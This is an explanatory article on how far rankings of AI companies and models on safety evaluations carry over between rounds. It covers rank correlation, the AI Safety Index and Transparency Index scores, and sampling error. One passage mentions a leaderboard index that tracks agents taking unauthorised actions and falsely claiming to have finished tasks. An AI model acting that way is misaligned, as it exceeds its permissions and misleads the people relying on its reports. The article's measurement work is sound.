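# When rankings of AI systems on safety evaluations can be predicted from earlier rounds

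## What is ranked, what counts as a round, and how agreement is measured

A safety evaluation is a structured attempt to measure how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the company that builds it, avoids causing harm. Researchers may send a model several hundred dangerous requests and count the refusals, or a panel of experts may grade a company's safety policies. The publisher usually ranks the results, and many publishers repeat the evaluation as new systems come out. Each published edition or run that yields a ranking is a round. The ranking in one round sometimes predicts the next very well and sometimes hardly at all.

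### Companies, test scores and votes

Some rankings compare companies by their conduct. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, seven outside experts graded nine developers from A to F. Such rankings cover few companies and depend on human judgement of what each company publishes, promises and does.

Other rankings compare models by their scores on fixed tests, each with a set list of prompts and a set way of scoring the replies. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) brings together five of these tests, which cover social bias, requests that almost anyone would call harmful, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), borderline requests that a model might refuse too strictly, and attempts to draw out harmful behaviour. For the jailbreak test, HarmBench, Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page holds the replies of 81 models to 400 requests. The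 judge, meaning the model or person that decides whether a response counts as harmful, is a classifier in this case. Researchers can use such verdicts to compute a refusal rate or an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts to obtain harmful behaviour that succeed, so lower is safer.

A model that refused every request would rank first if only refusals counted. Artificial Analysis, in *Toward a safer future* (2026), therefore combined the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate at which models answer harmless ones, and gave refusals more weight. Different weights can produce a different ranking from the same replies.

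Users' votes produce a further kind of ranking. The best-known example is the Arena leaderboard, which a collaboration of university researchers launched in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer, calls a tie or rejects both. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. As Arena's *FAQ* explains, the ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo system in chess. On the Elo scale the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings R:

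P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated model, but most gaps are far smaller. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard at Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led by 7 points. By the formula, voters would prefer it to the runner-up about 51 times in 100.

Arena's main leaderboards rank models by what people like, not by safety. They are still useful for comparison because they have far more data and far more frequent rounds than any safety index. Arena has also moved closer to measuring safety. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records the launch in October of an Alignment Index, which uses real sessions with agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) to track failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have finished a job.

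None of these rankings can substitute for another. A company may have a good testing policy and a model that is easy to jailbreak, so a forecast of the company's grade can't be used to predict its model's score.

### The same test, a changed test, new models

In the simplest case, the next round puts the same models through the same test. Since neither has changed, any reversal (two models swapping order between rounds) must come from the measurement, such as a different sample of replies, a stricter judge, or more votes. The forecaster has to estimate how much of each gap (the difference in score between two models) was due to chance.

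A name that appears in two rounds may not refer to the same model in both. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, had to sort 129 names to follow unchanged models through Arena's voting records. They found 33 dated versions that vendors publish as fixed, 73 models whose trained parameters anyone can download, and 23 names that can point to a changing model, which they excluded. Even a fixed version can run with a different hidden instruction or a different limit on answer length.

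In other rounds the models stay the same and the test changes. On 12 October 2026 Arena replaced its score for how well agents use the command line. The old score counted how many turns an agent took to recover from an error, so an agent that never made one earned no credit. The new score counts errors per command, and a language model now decides what qualifies as an error. Arena reported that "many models have shifted", although the agents themselves had not changed. After a change like this, a forecaster needs to know whether the new test measures the same quality as the old one. A long record of stable rankings on the old test doesn't help much in judging that, and neither does a shared name. Stanford AIMS Lab's HarmBench results come from sending harmful requests directly, whereas the original HarmBench uses 16 attack methods and a different judge.

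New models have no earlier score to project forward, so the forecaster has to reason from the developer's previous models or from models of similar design. New models can also push existing ones down the ranking. Arena added five models to its text leaderboard on 25 September 2026, and a model could have dropped five places that day without any existing model overtaking it. The usual remedy is to re-rank the models that appear in both rounds among themselves and compare those ranks.

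That remedy does not always work. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order of the leaders, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The essay traces this to a problem from social choice theory: how to merge many orderings into one, which has no perfect solution.

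Most rounds mix these cases. Company indices don't fit any of them well, because most of the same companies return but their conduct has changed, so even an unchanged questionnaire measures different conduct.

### Why ranks and scores can come apart

A ranking keeps only the order of the scores. If every score rises by ten points, or every score halves, the ranking stays the same, but a forecast that the scores would not change is wrong.

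*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) closely followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs for image recognition. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 per cent, but the order of the models was almost exactly the same. A lead of one percentage point on the old photographs became a larger lead on the new ones, which makes reversals less likely.

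Chen and colleagues found a similar split in human judgements, with Arena voters becoming harder to please but still preferring the same models. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of voters who rejected both answers from the same two unchanged models averaged 17.1 per cent and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among voters who did choose, the stronger model's share of the votes showed no trend in 2024 (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). That share had fallen in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes, so the finding of no trend comes from the period with the most data.

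The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay concludes from the image-recognition years that rankings replicate to a surprising degree even though scores do not, but warns that this stability does not carry over to benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models. Several prominent safety rankings are composites of this kind, so the ImageNet result is encouraging but not enough to rely on.

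Just as often, the order changes even though scores hardly move, because the models were nearly level to begin with. In a November 2026 table from Arena, the models in fourth to eighth place scored between 1,507 and 1,501 points, each with a margin of error of 3 to 6 points. A model in that group could drop four places through a change too small to detect. When it was still called LMArena, Arena introduced a "rank spread" to show this uncertainty by giving the best and worst rank a model could hold, given every model's margin of error. The eighth-place model's spread ran from 3rd to 14th.

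Scores on fixed safety tests can bunch together in the same way. Stanford AIMS Lab marks its HarmBench results as saturated, meaning that most systems score near the best possible value. On a 400-item test, each reply counts for a quarter of a percentage point, so systems next to each other in the ranking may differ by only two or three replies.

### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

Researchers commonly use two coefficients to measure how closely two rankings agree. Both range from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones.

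Kendall's tau works on pairs. It is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite order. With n systems and no ties,

τ = (same-order pairs − reversed pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Spearman's rho is the correlation between the rank numbers. With d for the difference between a system's two ranks, and again no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Take four invented models, W, X, Y and Z, of which X and Y swap places between rounds.

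| Model | Rank in round 1 | Rank in round 2 | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Y | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Four models make six pairs. Five pairs keep their order and one reverses, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. Both coefficients measure the same change in ranking but on different scales, so a rho of 0.80 does not mean better agreement than a tau of 0.67.

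Tau and rho also respond differently to large moves. Suppose W and X swap, and so do Y and Z. These two reversals give a tau of 0.33 and a rho of 0.60. If instead W falls from first to third while X and Y each move up one, there are still two reversals and tau is unchanged, but rho drops to 0.40. This is because rho squares each change in rank, so one long fall lowers it more than several short ones. Tau has the more practical interpretation for forecasting, because (1 + τ)/2 is the probability that a pair picked at random kept its order. In the earlier worked example, that is 0.83, or five pairs in six.

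Ties are common in letter grades and on saturated tests, and tau and rho both need adjusting for them. A variant of tau called tau-b shrinks the denominator to account for tied pairs. For rho, tied systems each get the average of the ranks they occupy, and the analyst computes an ordinary correlation on the resulting ranks instead of using the shortcut above.

Two unrelated rankings give an average of 0 on either coefficient, which means half the pairs in the same order. Individual results scatter widely around that average when the list is short. Four models have 24 possible orders, and four of those orders give a tau of 0.67 or more. Pure luck therefore matches the worked example one time in six. For longer lists the standard deviation under chance is √(2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1))) for tau and 1/√(n − 1) for rho:

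| Systems ranked | Pairs | Chance spread of tau | Chance spread of rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 81 | 3,240 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

With nine companies, shuffled rankings reach a tau of 0.5 about 4 per cent of the time.

Forecasters want to know whether agreement between two rounds of the same evaluation is nearer 0.5 or 0.9. This takes much more data than ruling out chance, and hardly anyone supposes that the rounds are unrelated. For example, *RehearsalBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models predict the effects of changes inside companies, compared its ranking of 12 models with a ranking by performance on real changes. Rho was 0.92, and a permutation test put the probability of so high a value by chance at 0.0002. But the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.50 to 0.92, and it didn't account for the uncertainty in the benchmark's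 own scores.

A coefficient means little without the range of systems it covers, because in a long list the easy pairs far outnumber the interesting ones. Arena's 427 models make 90,951 pairs, of which the top ten account for 45. If the order of the top ten were reversed and everything else stayed the same, tau would still be 0.999.

### The persistence forecast

The simplest prediction, called the persistence forecast, is that the next round will have the same order as the last. It takes no effort to make, and it is the baseline that any other method has to beat, whether a statistical model or a prediction market, where people trade on the outcome.

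The accuracy of persistence follows directly from tau. In the invented example, persistence gets five of the six pairs right. A method that predicted the swap of X and Y would get all six, while one that predicted a swap of W and X instead would get only four. Predicting a reversal improves expected accuracy only when the reversal is more likely than not, which is seldom true without specific news about the pair. A good method may well predict the same order as persistence, but it can also estimate how likely each pair is to keep its order, for example 99 per cent for one pair and 55 per cent for another, whereas persistence treats both as settled.

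Persistence works best when the same models take the same test and the gaps between them are wide. Applying it to a changed test implicitly assumes that the new version measures what the old one did. Persistence doesn't predict the order of tied systems or the ranks of new models, so a forecaster who wants a complete baseline has to add a rule, such as giving each new model the rank of its developer's previous model.

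## Company safety rankings over successive rounds

Two indices have ranked AI companies often enough to test the persistence forecast. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has published its AI Safety Index four times since December 2024, and the same three companies have led every round. Stanford CRFM has published three rounds of its Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose about their models. The two companies that ranked highest in its first round ranked lowest in the third.

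### Four rounds of the AI Safety Index

Reviewers give each company a letter grade in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Grades are converted to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The Future of Life Institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains with equal weight to get an overall score. The overall scores here are from the institute's reports; Z.ai appeared as Zhipu AI in the first two.

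| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
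| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

New companies have joined each time, so agreement between two rounds has to rest on the companies that appear in both.

| Rounds compared | Companies in both | Pairs in the same order | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and Summer 2025 | 6 | 12 of 15 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Summer 2025 and Winter 2025 | 7 | 20 of 21 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 | 8 | 23 of 28 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

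A persistence forecast would therefore have ordered between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs correctly. With so few companies, the lower figures are not far from what chance can produce. Six companies in random order reach a tau of 0.60 or more about 7 per cent of the time, and eight reach 0.64 or more about 1.6 per cent of the time. Only the middle comparison is very hard to attribute to chance, which would produce a result at least as strong about once in 700 times.

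The rows also cover different sets of companies. For the six that appear in every round, tau between consecutive rounds was 0.60, 0.87 and 0.60. Tau between December 2024 and Summer 2026 was also 0.60, so the nineteen-month-old ranking predicted the Summer 2026 order as well as the previous round's ranking did. Six companies are too few to conclude that a ranking's age doesn't matter, but there is no sign here that rankings become steadily less predictive as they age.

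### Where the reversals fall

Nine of the 64 company pairs in the three comparisons changed order. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind held the top three places throughout, so the pairs can be grouped by whether they include one of these three.

| Pair | December 2024 to Summer 2025 | Summer 2025 to Winter 2025 | Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two leaders | 1 of 3 reversed | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |
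| A leader and a lower company | 0 of 9 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 36 |
| Two lower companies | 2 of 3 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 19 |

No company outside the leading group has ever overtaken one inside it. The order within the group has changed once, in Summer 2025, when OpenAI passed Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute credited OpenAI with being the only company to publish its whistleblowing policy, taking a more robust approach to risk in its safety framework, and testing models before applying safety measures to them.

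The size of the gap between companies' scores explains much of this pattern. All 42 pairs more than half a point apart kept their order, while 9 of the 22 closer pairs reversed. The largest lead to be overturned was Zhipu AI's 0.46-point lead over Meta in December 2024. The half-point cut-off was chosen after the results were known, and the same few companies appear in many of the pairs, so the pattern seen in the first four rounds may not hold in the fifth.

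A single tau for the whole list can be misleading, as it is for Winter 2025. The lower five companies (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) were within 0.19 points of each other, and the best of them was 0.91 points below third place. In the next round, 5 of the 10 pairs among these companies reversed, giving a tau of 0 within the group, while all 18 pairs that involved a top-three company kept their order. The overall tau of 0.64 averages these two results, so it overstates the stability of the order among the lower five and understates it for the other pairs.

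The letter grades had already shown how little separated the lower five companies. Those in fourth to seventh place all had an overall grade of D and were separated only by their decimal scores. Alibaba Cloud, in eighth place, had a D−.

The leaders' scores also changed less, by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07 points between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026. Among the lower five, the smallest change was 0.11, for Alibaba Cloud, which was more than the gap between any two neighbours in the group. A company's rank can stay stable while its score changes a lot if no other company is close enough to pass. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47, but it ranked seventh of seven, seventh of eight and eighth of nine.

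The most recent round isn't always the best predictor. Among the seven companies that appear in all of the last three rounds, the Summer 2025 ranking correctly predicted the Summer 2026 order of 19 of 21 pairs, while the later Winter 2025 ranking predicted 18. Meta and Z.ai account for the difference. Meta led by 0.44 points in Summer 2025, Z.ai led by 0.02 in Winter 2025, and Meta led by 0.44 again in Summer 2026. Averaging each company's two earlier scores would have correctly put Meta ahead.

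### Why xAI fell and Meta rose

The largest change in rank in the index came in Summer 2026, when xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. In the same round, Meta climbed from sixth to fourth. Meta's score rose by 0.22 points, but its old score of 1.10 would also have earned fourth place, because every other company in the lower group fell below 0.9.

Much of the two companies' swap in rank comes from their scores in a single domain. In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute published numerical scores for each domain, so a reader can recompute the ranking with any one domain left out.

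| Domain, Winter 2025 | xAI | Z.ai | Meta | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.18 | 1.50 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Current harms | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.43 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.50 | 0.88 | 1.62 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Existential safety | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 1.92 | 0.85 | 1.74 | 1.54 |

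Meta had the lowest score of all eight companies for information sharing. Without that domain, Meta would already have ranked fourth in Winter 2025, with an average of 1.15, compared with 0.97 for xAI and 0.96 for Z.ai. Meta's low mark for information sharing reflected its leaders' record of publicly dismissing existential risk and its lobbying against several AI laws. xAI scored higher because Elon Musk often spoke about extreme risks and because the company released its system prompt, the hidden instructions that steer a model, after two incidents involving unauthorised changes.

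By Summer 2026, Meta's grade for information sharing had risen from D− to D+, and xAI's had fallen from C to D. Reviewers noticed a change in Meta's attitude to risk after a leadership reshuffle but still described its disclosure record as weak. They observed that xAI as a company was largely silent on policy, regardless of what its chief executive said.

Changes in other domains had the same effect. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta had carried out more internal and external evaluations and given more detail on how it identifies risks and models threats. These steps raised its grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks, and its governance grade also rose. Its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D−, and one reviewer cited its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including a lack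 of any data on whether its models could automate AI research, and no defined authority for decisions under its safety framework. Its governance grade fell from D to F. Reports that people had used its Grok model to generate child sexual abuse material on a large scale drew severe criticism, but xAI's grade for current harms was already an F and could not fall further.

Encouraging remarks in one edition were a poor guide to which companies would rise in the next. The Winter 2025 report did suggest that Meta's new safety framework might lead to fuller disclosure, but it praised xAI for the same step, and xAI then had the second-largest fall of any company. The report also noted that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk, but Z.ai's grade in that domain stayed at F.

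### What changed between editions

A company's score can move because its conduct changed or because the index did. The published methods show several changes in each edition.

| | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Company added | – | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud | Mistral |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
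| Reviewers who joined | – | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewers who left | – | 2 | 0 | 2 |

New companies should matter least, because reviewers grade each company against fixed standards and not against the others. However, the choice of companies depends on capability, so a forecaster can't assume that every company will be ranked again. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute selected companies for Summer 2026, but the institute kept it in for "one additional iteration".

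The indicators changed most between the first two editions, when their number fell from 42 to 33. For Winter 2025 the institute removed two tests of robustness to attack, one from the UK's AI Security Institute and one from the technology company Cisco, because nobody could repeat them on new models. It added a set of tests from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and three indicators for voluntary commitments. It also moved the indicator for lobbying and policy from governance to information sharing. This kind of move can change a company's overall score even if its lobbying stays the same, because each domain counts for one-sixth of the score however many indicators it has. In Summer 2026 the institute kept all 35 indicators and added two to the current harms domain, for serious safety incidents and for military use.

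In Winter 2025, the institute also began giving reviewers a briefing on Chinese regulation for each domain, so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by the voluntary policies common in the West. DeepSeek rose by 0.65 points and Z.ai by 0.50, the two largest gains of that round. The briefing may well have contributed, along with two new reviewers, one of whom heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. But the briefing and both reviewers stayed for Summer 2026, when DeepSeek fell by 0.55 and Z.ai by 0.24, so they cannot fully explain the rise and fall.

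Four people have served on every panel: David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell. Rankings agreed most between the Summer and Winter 2025 editions, the only consecutive editions between which no reviewer left. That interval was also the shortest, with less than five months between the closing dates for evidence, compared with nearly seven for the next. Three comparisons are too few to tell whether the continuity of the panel, the shorter interval or something else kept the order stable.

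Companies also differ in what they tell the institute. For each edition, the institute surveys them about practices they rarely make public, such as whistleblowing policies and the internal use of unreleased models. In Summer 2025, only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI answered. Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them in Winter 2025, bringing the total to five of eight companies. In Summer 2026, five of nine answered, including Meta but not xAI.

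Answering the survey helps a company because participation is itself an indicator under information sharing, and because the answers give reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. In Winter 2025, for instance, xAI had no public whistleblowing policy but used the survey to describe who oversees whistleblowing and how the company protects staff who come forward. xAI gave no such answers in the next round, and its governance grade fell to F.

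All three companies that began answering the survey in these rounds gained points, and the one that stopped lost points. This is weak evidence, from only four cases, that answering affects a company's score. DeepSeek has not answered in any of the three rounds it has appeared in, yet its score has changed more than those of the other four companies.

### What confidential grades keep from the reader

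The institute publishes only average grades and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential so that reviewers can be candid. Readers can't calculate how much reviewers disagreed about a company or the margin of error on its score. For example, they can't tell whether most reviewers preferred xAI to Z.ai in Winter 2025 or whether one generous grade put xAI ahead.

Publishing only average grades also makes scores harder to compare across rounds. A score may fall because the same reviewers became harsher or because a generous reviewer left. With the individual grades, a reader could re-rank the companies using only the four people who served on every panel and see whether the reversals remained. Not every reviewer grades every domain, so a reader also cannot tell whose grades went into each average.

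In Winter 2025, a single changed grade could have reversed the order of xAI and Z.ai, whose overall scores were 0.05 apart, or of Z.ai and Meta, whose scores were 0.02 apart. The effect depends on how many people graded the domain, and the institute required at least three. If exactly three did, changing one grade by a full letter, such as from D to C, would move the domain score by 0.33 and the overall score by 0.06. If all eight reviewers did, the overall score would move by 0.02.

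This arithmetic shows the effect of one grade, but not how often reviewers differ by that much. Sampling error causes similar problems in rankings of models, but the publishers of those rankings can usually report a margin of error. The institute could similarly publish the standard deviation of each company's grades without identifying individual reviewers.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral, a French developer, entered the index in Summer 2026 and came last with 0.33 points. The company told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, that the framework does not suit its approach to developing AI models. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that the institute had contacted the company "many, many times" about its survey without getting an answer.

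The objection has some merit. One indicator measures whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is much harder once users run the model on their own computers. The three Chinese companies in the index also release open models, and all three rank in the lower half.

Any disadvantage to open developers does not explain why Mistral ranked below Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87) and DeepSeek (0.47). Reviewers also marked Mistral down for reasons that have little to do with openness: it had published no safety framework, did poorly on safety benchmarks, and had leaders who consistently played down the risks of advanced AI. If the scoring framework puts open developers at a disadvantage, it does so in every round, which would make the ranking easier to predict even if it were less fair.

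The same press report ranked DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but the Future of Life Institute's own scorecard has Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth. This error would lower tau between the last two rounds from 0.64 to 0.57. With eight companies, a forecaster who collects results from news stories can easily mistake a reporting error for a change in the ranking.

### Three rounds of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

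The Foundation Model Transparency Index is older than the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute lists the older index's first two rounds, from October 2023 and May 2024, among the work that the AI Safety Index builds on. A third round followed in 2025. In both indexes, outsiders score a small group of companies against a list of indicators. Transparency is only one part of what the AI Safety Index grades, so the two should not be expected to rank companies in the same order.

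Six companies were in all three rounds. Among these six, Meta and OpenAI held the first two places in 2023 and the last two in 2025. This alone settles most of the comparison. Each of the two companies had been ahead of the other four and ended behind them, so at least 8 of the 15 pairs reversed. Even if all seven remaining pairs had kept their order,

τ = (7 − 8)/15 = −0.07

is the highest value that tau could take. A persistence forecast made in 2023 for the 2025 round would have got no more than 7 of 15 pairs right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. On the AI Safety Index, the order of December 2024 still got 12 of 15 right in Summer 2026.

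The longer interval here, two years between the first and third rounds, does not fully explain the eight reversals. Each pair that was in opposite order in 2023 and 2025 must have reversed either before or after the 2024 round, so at least one of the two steps had four or more reversals. For that step, tau was at most (11 − 4)/15, or 0.47. The lowest tau between consecutive rounds of the AI Safety Index is higher, at 0.60 for the same number of companies.

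Three things could have caused the large changes in ranking: new indicators, fewer reports from companies, and real changes in what companies disclose. Stanford CRFM revised the indicators for 2025, but a revision changes the order only where companies score differently on the indicators it added or removed. Rescoring two rounds on only the indicators they share would remove the reversals caused by the revision, and any that remained would need another explanation. This requires scores for each indicator, not just totals.

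The share of companies that submitted reports on their own practices also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Without a report, the people scoring a company must rely on what it has published elsewhere, and they may miss relevant information or find none. Again, the rankings could change mainly when some companies keep reporting and others stop.

Real change is the hardest of the three to isolate, because it overlaps with the fall in reporting. A company that stops submitting a report has become less transparent, even if it treats its data and users exactly as before, so its lower score on a transparency index is correct. A missing report is harder to interpret on the AI Safety Index, because the company may have a good whistleblowing policy that it has chosen not to describe. For both indexes, a forecaster can often find out whether a company has answered this year's questions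 before the scores come out, and can use that information to improve on a prediction based only on last year's rank.

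## Small score differences and measurement error

If a test scores models on a list of prompts, anyone who knows the number of prompts and two models' failure rates can estimate the chance that the models will swap places in the next round. Outsiders can't calculate such odds for the closely matched lower-ranked companies in the AI Safety Index.

### From a gap to the chance of a reversal

A model's failure rate depends partly on which prompts happen to be in the test. Suppose a model fails on a share p of n prompts, and the prompts are a random sample of all those the test's makers could have chosen. The standard error (SE) of the failure rate is roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate on all possible prompts:

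SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that evaluators report a standard error with every score. For two models, A and B, with separate samples of prompts, the standard error of the gap is

SE of gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Suppose model A fails on 8 of 200 prompts (4 per cent) and model B fails on 12 of another 200 (6 per cent). Their standard errors are 1.39 and 1.68 percentage points, so the two-point gap has a standard error of 2.18 points, which is larger than the gap itself. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, and so ranges from A failing 6.3 points less often than B to B failing 2.3 points less often than A.

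Now suppose the next round gives both models 200 new prompts each. If A really were two points safer, it would come out ahead with probability 0.82. But the two points are only an estimate, and its error is as large as the error the next round will have. Counting both errors multiplies the standard error by √2:

P(same order) = Φ(gap / (√2 × SE of gap))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below the point x standard deviations above its mean. In the example, x is 0.65, so the probability that a repeat gives the same order is 0.74, and the models would swap places in about one repeat in four.

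| Prompts per model | SE of the two-point gap | Chance of the same order in a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.18 points | 0.74 |
| 500 | 1.38 points | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 points | 0.93 |
| 2,000 | 0.69 points | 0.98 |

The probability reaches the higher figures only if both rounds are large. If only the next round grows to 2,000 prompts, the probability rises from 0.74 to 0.81, and making that round even larger cannot raise it above 0.82.

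The formula assumes that the models haven't changed and that the forecaster knows nothing about them except these scores. It also approximates the failure counts with a bell curve, which is rough when there are only 8 and 12 failures. The models would tie in about one repeat in 20.

For other tests, the size of the gap in standard errors is enough to estimate how often the order will hold. Two systems whose scores differ by one standard error keep their order in 76 per cent of repeats, rising to 92 per cent for two standard errors and 98 per cent for three. A gap that only just passes the usual test of statistical significance will therefore reverse in about one repeat in twelve.

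### Shared prompts, similar prompts and random replies

Most tests give every model the same prompts. This usually makes the gap more precise, because an unusually hard set of prompts raises both failure rates together. Miller's formula for this case subtracts the shared part of the error, with r for the correlation between the two models' results across prompts:

SE of gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

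Suppose A and B had taken the same 200 prompts and had five failures in common. Then r is about 0.49, and the models differ on only ten prompts, three that only A failed and seven that only B failed. The standard error of the gap falls to 1.57 points, and the chance of the same order in a repeat with new shared prompts rises from 0.74 to 0.82. Sharing prompts also reduces the number needed. By Miller's sample-size formula, an evaluator needs about 1,860 separate prompts per model, or about 970 shared ones, to detect a true two-point gap four times in five at the 5 per cent significance level.

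Using similar prompts increases the standard error of a score. An evaluator learns less from ten rewordings of one request than from ten different requests, because a model that refuses one rewording will probably refuse the others. Miller measured this effect on three capability tests, using Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage of text, the standard error was 3.05 times as large once he allowed for the grouping. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in many languages, and only 1.10 times as large on the reading test RACE-H. Safety tests that put one harmful request into several jailbreaks are grouped in a similar way. If grouping doubled the standard error in the example with separate prompts, the chance of the same order would drop from 0.74 to 0.63.

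Randomness in the replies also adds error, because language models usually choose their words partly by chance and may refuse a prompt once but comply the next time. The basic formula already includes this variation if each model answers each prompt once, and evaluators can reduce it by averaging several replies to each prompt. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, four replies per question halve the variance (the square of the standard error). More replies can remove at most two-thirds of the original variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against turning down the setting that controls randomness, since this can change the model's behaviour and make the scores less precise.

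When the next round reuses the same prompts, the choice of prompts no longer adds error, but randomness in the replies still does. Model A might fail on the same eight prompts every time, in which case its score would not change. Or it might have a 4 per cent chance of failing on every prompt, in which case its score would vary as much as it would with new prompts. Telling these two cases apart requires several replies per prompt. A judge that makes mistakes adds another error, which more prompts won't remove if the mistakes favour one model.

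### Reliability and regression to the mean

The same reasoning extends from one pair to a whole ranking. Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between the models:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

In a hypothetical large group of models, the true failure rates average 5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 points. On 200 prompts, the measurement error has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which gives a reliability of 0.63. On 2,000 prompts, the reliability is 0.94.

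Reliability sets a ceiling on how well the scores in two rounds can correlate:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability in round 1 × reliability in round 2)

The correlation reaches this ceiling only if the models and the quality being tested stay the same. For normally distributed scores, the expected tau is (2/π) × arcsin of the correlation, so a forecaster can convert the ceiling into the share of pairs that a persistence forecast should order correctly.

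| Prompts in round 1 | Prompts in round 2 | Highest expected correlation | Expected tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 72% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 78% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 89% |

A tau of 0.43 between two 200-prompt rounds would therefore be no evidence that any model had changed.

Reliability also determines how far a top score is likely to fall back. The model in first place is probably good, but it probably also had some luck, and the luck won't carry over to a new set of prompts. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The best estimate of a model's next score is

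average + reliability × (measured score − average)

In the imagined group, a model that failed on 1 per cent of 200 prompts has an expected failure rate of about 2.5 per cent next time. A developer could easily mistake this increase for a decline in safety.

If every model was tested on the same number of prompts, these adjustments pull all the scores towards the average by the same proportion, so the predicted order stays the same. They can change the order when some scores are more precise than others. A model that failed on 2 per cent of 2,000 prompts has an expected failure rate of 2.2 per cent, which is lower than the expected rate for the model that failed on 1 per cent of 200. This matters on leaderboards such as Arena's, where new models have far fewer votes than old ones.

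### What happened with school league tables

Rankings of schools and hospitals have the same problem. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) examined such comparisons in *League Tables and Their Limitations* and urged readers to account for uncertainty before interpreting apparent differences.

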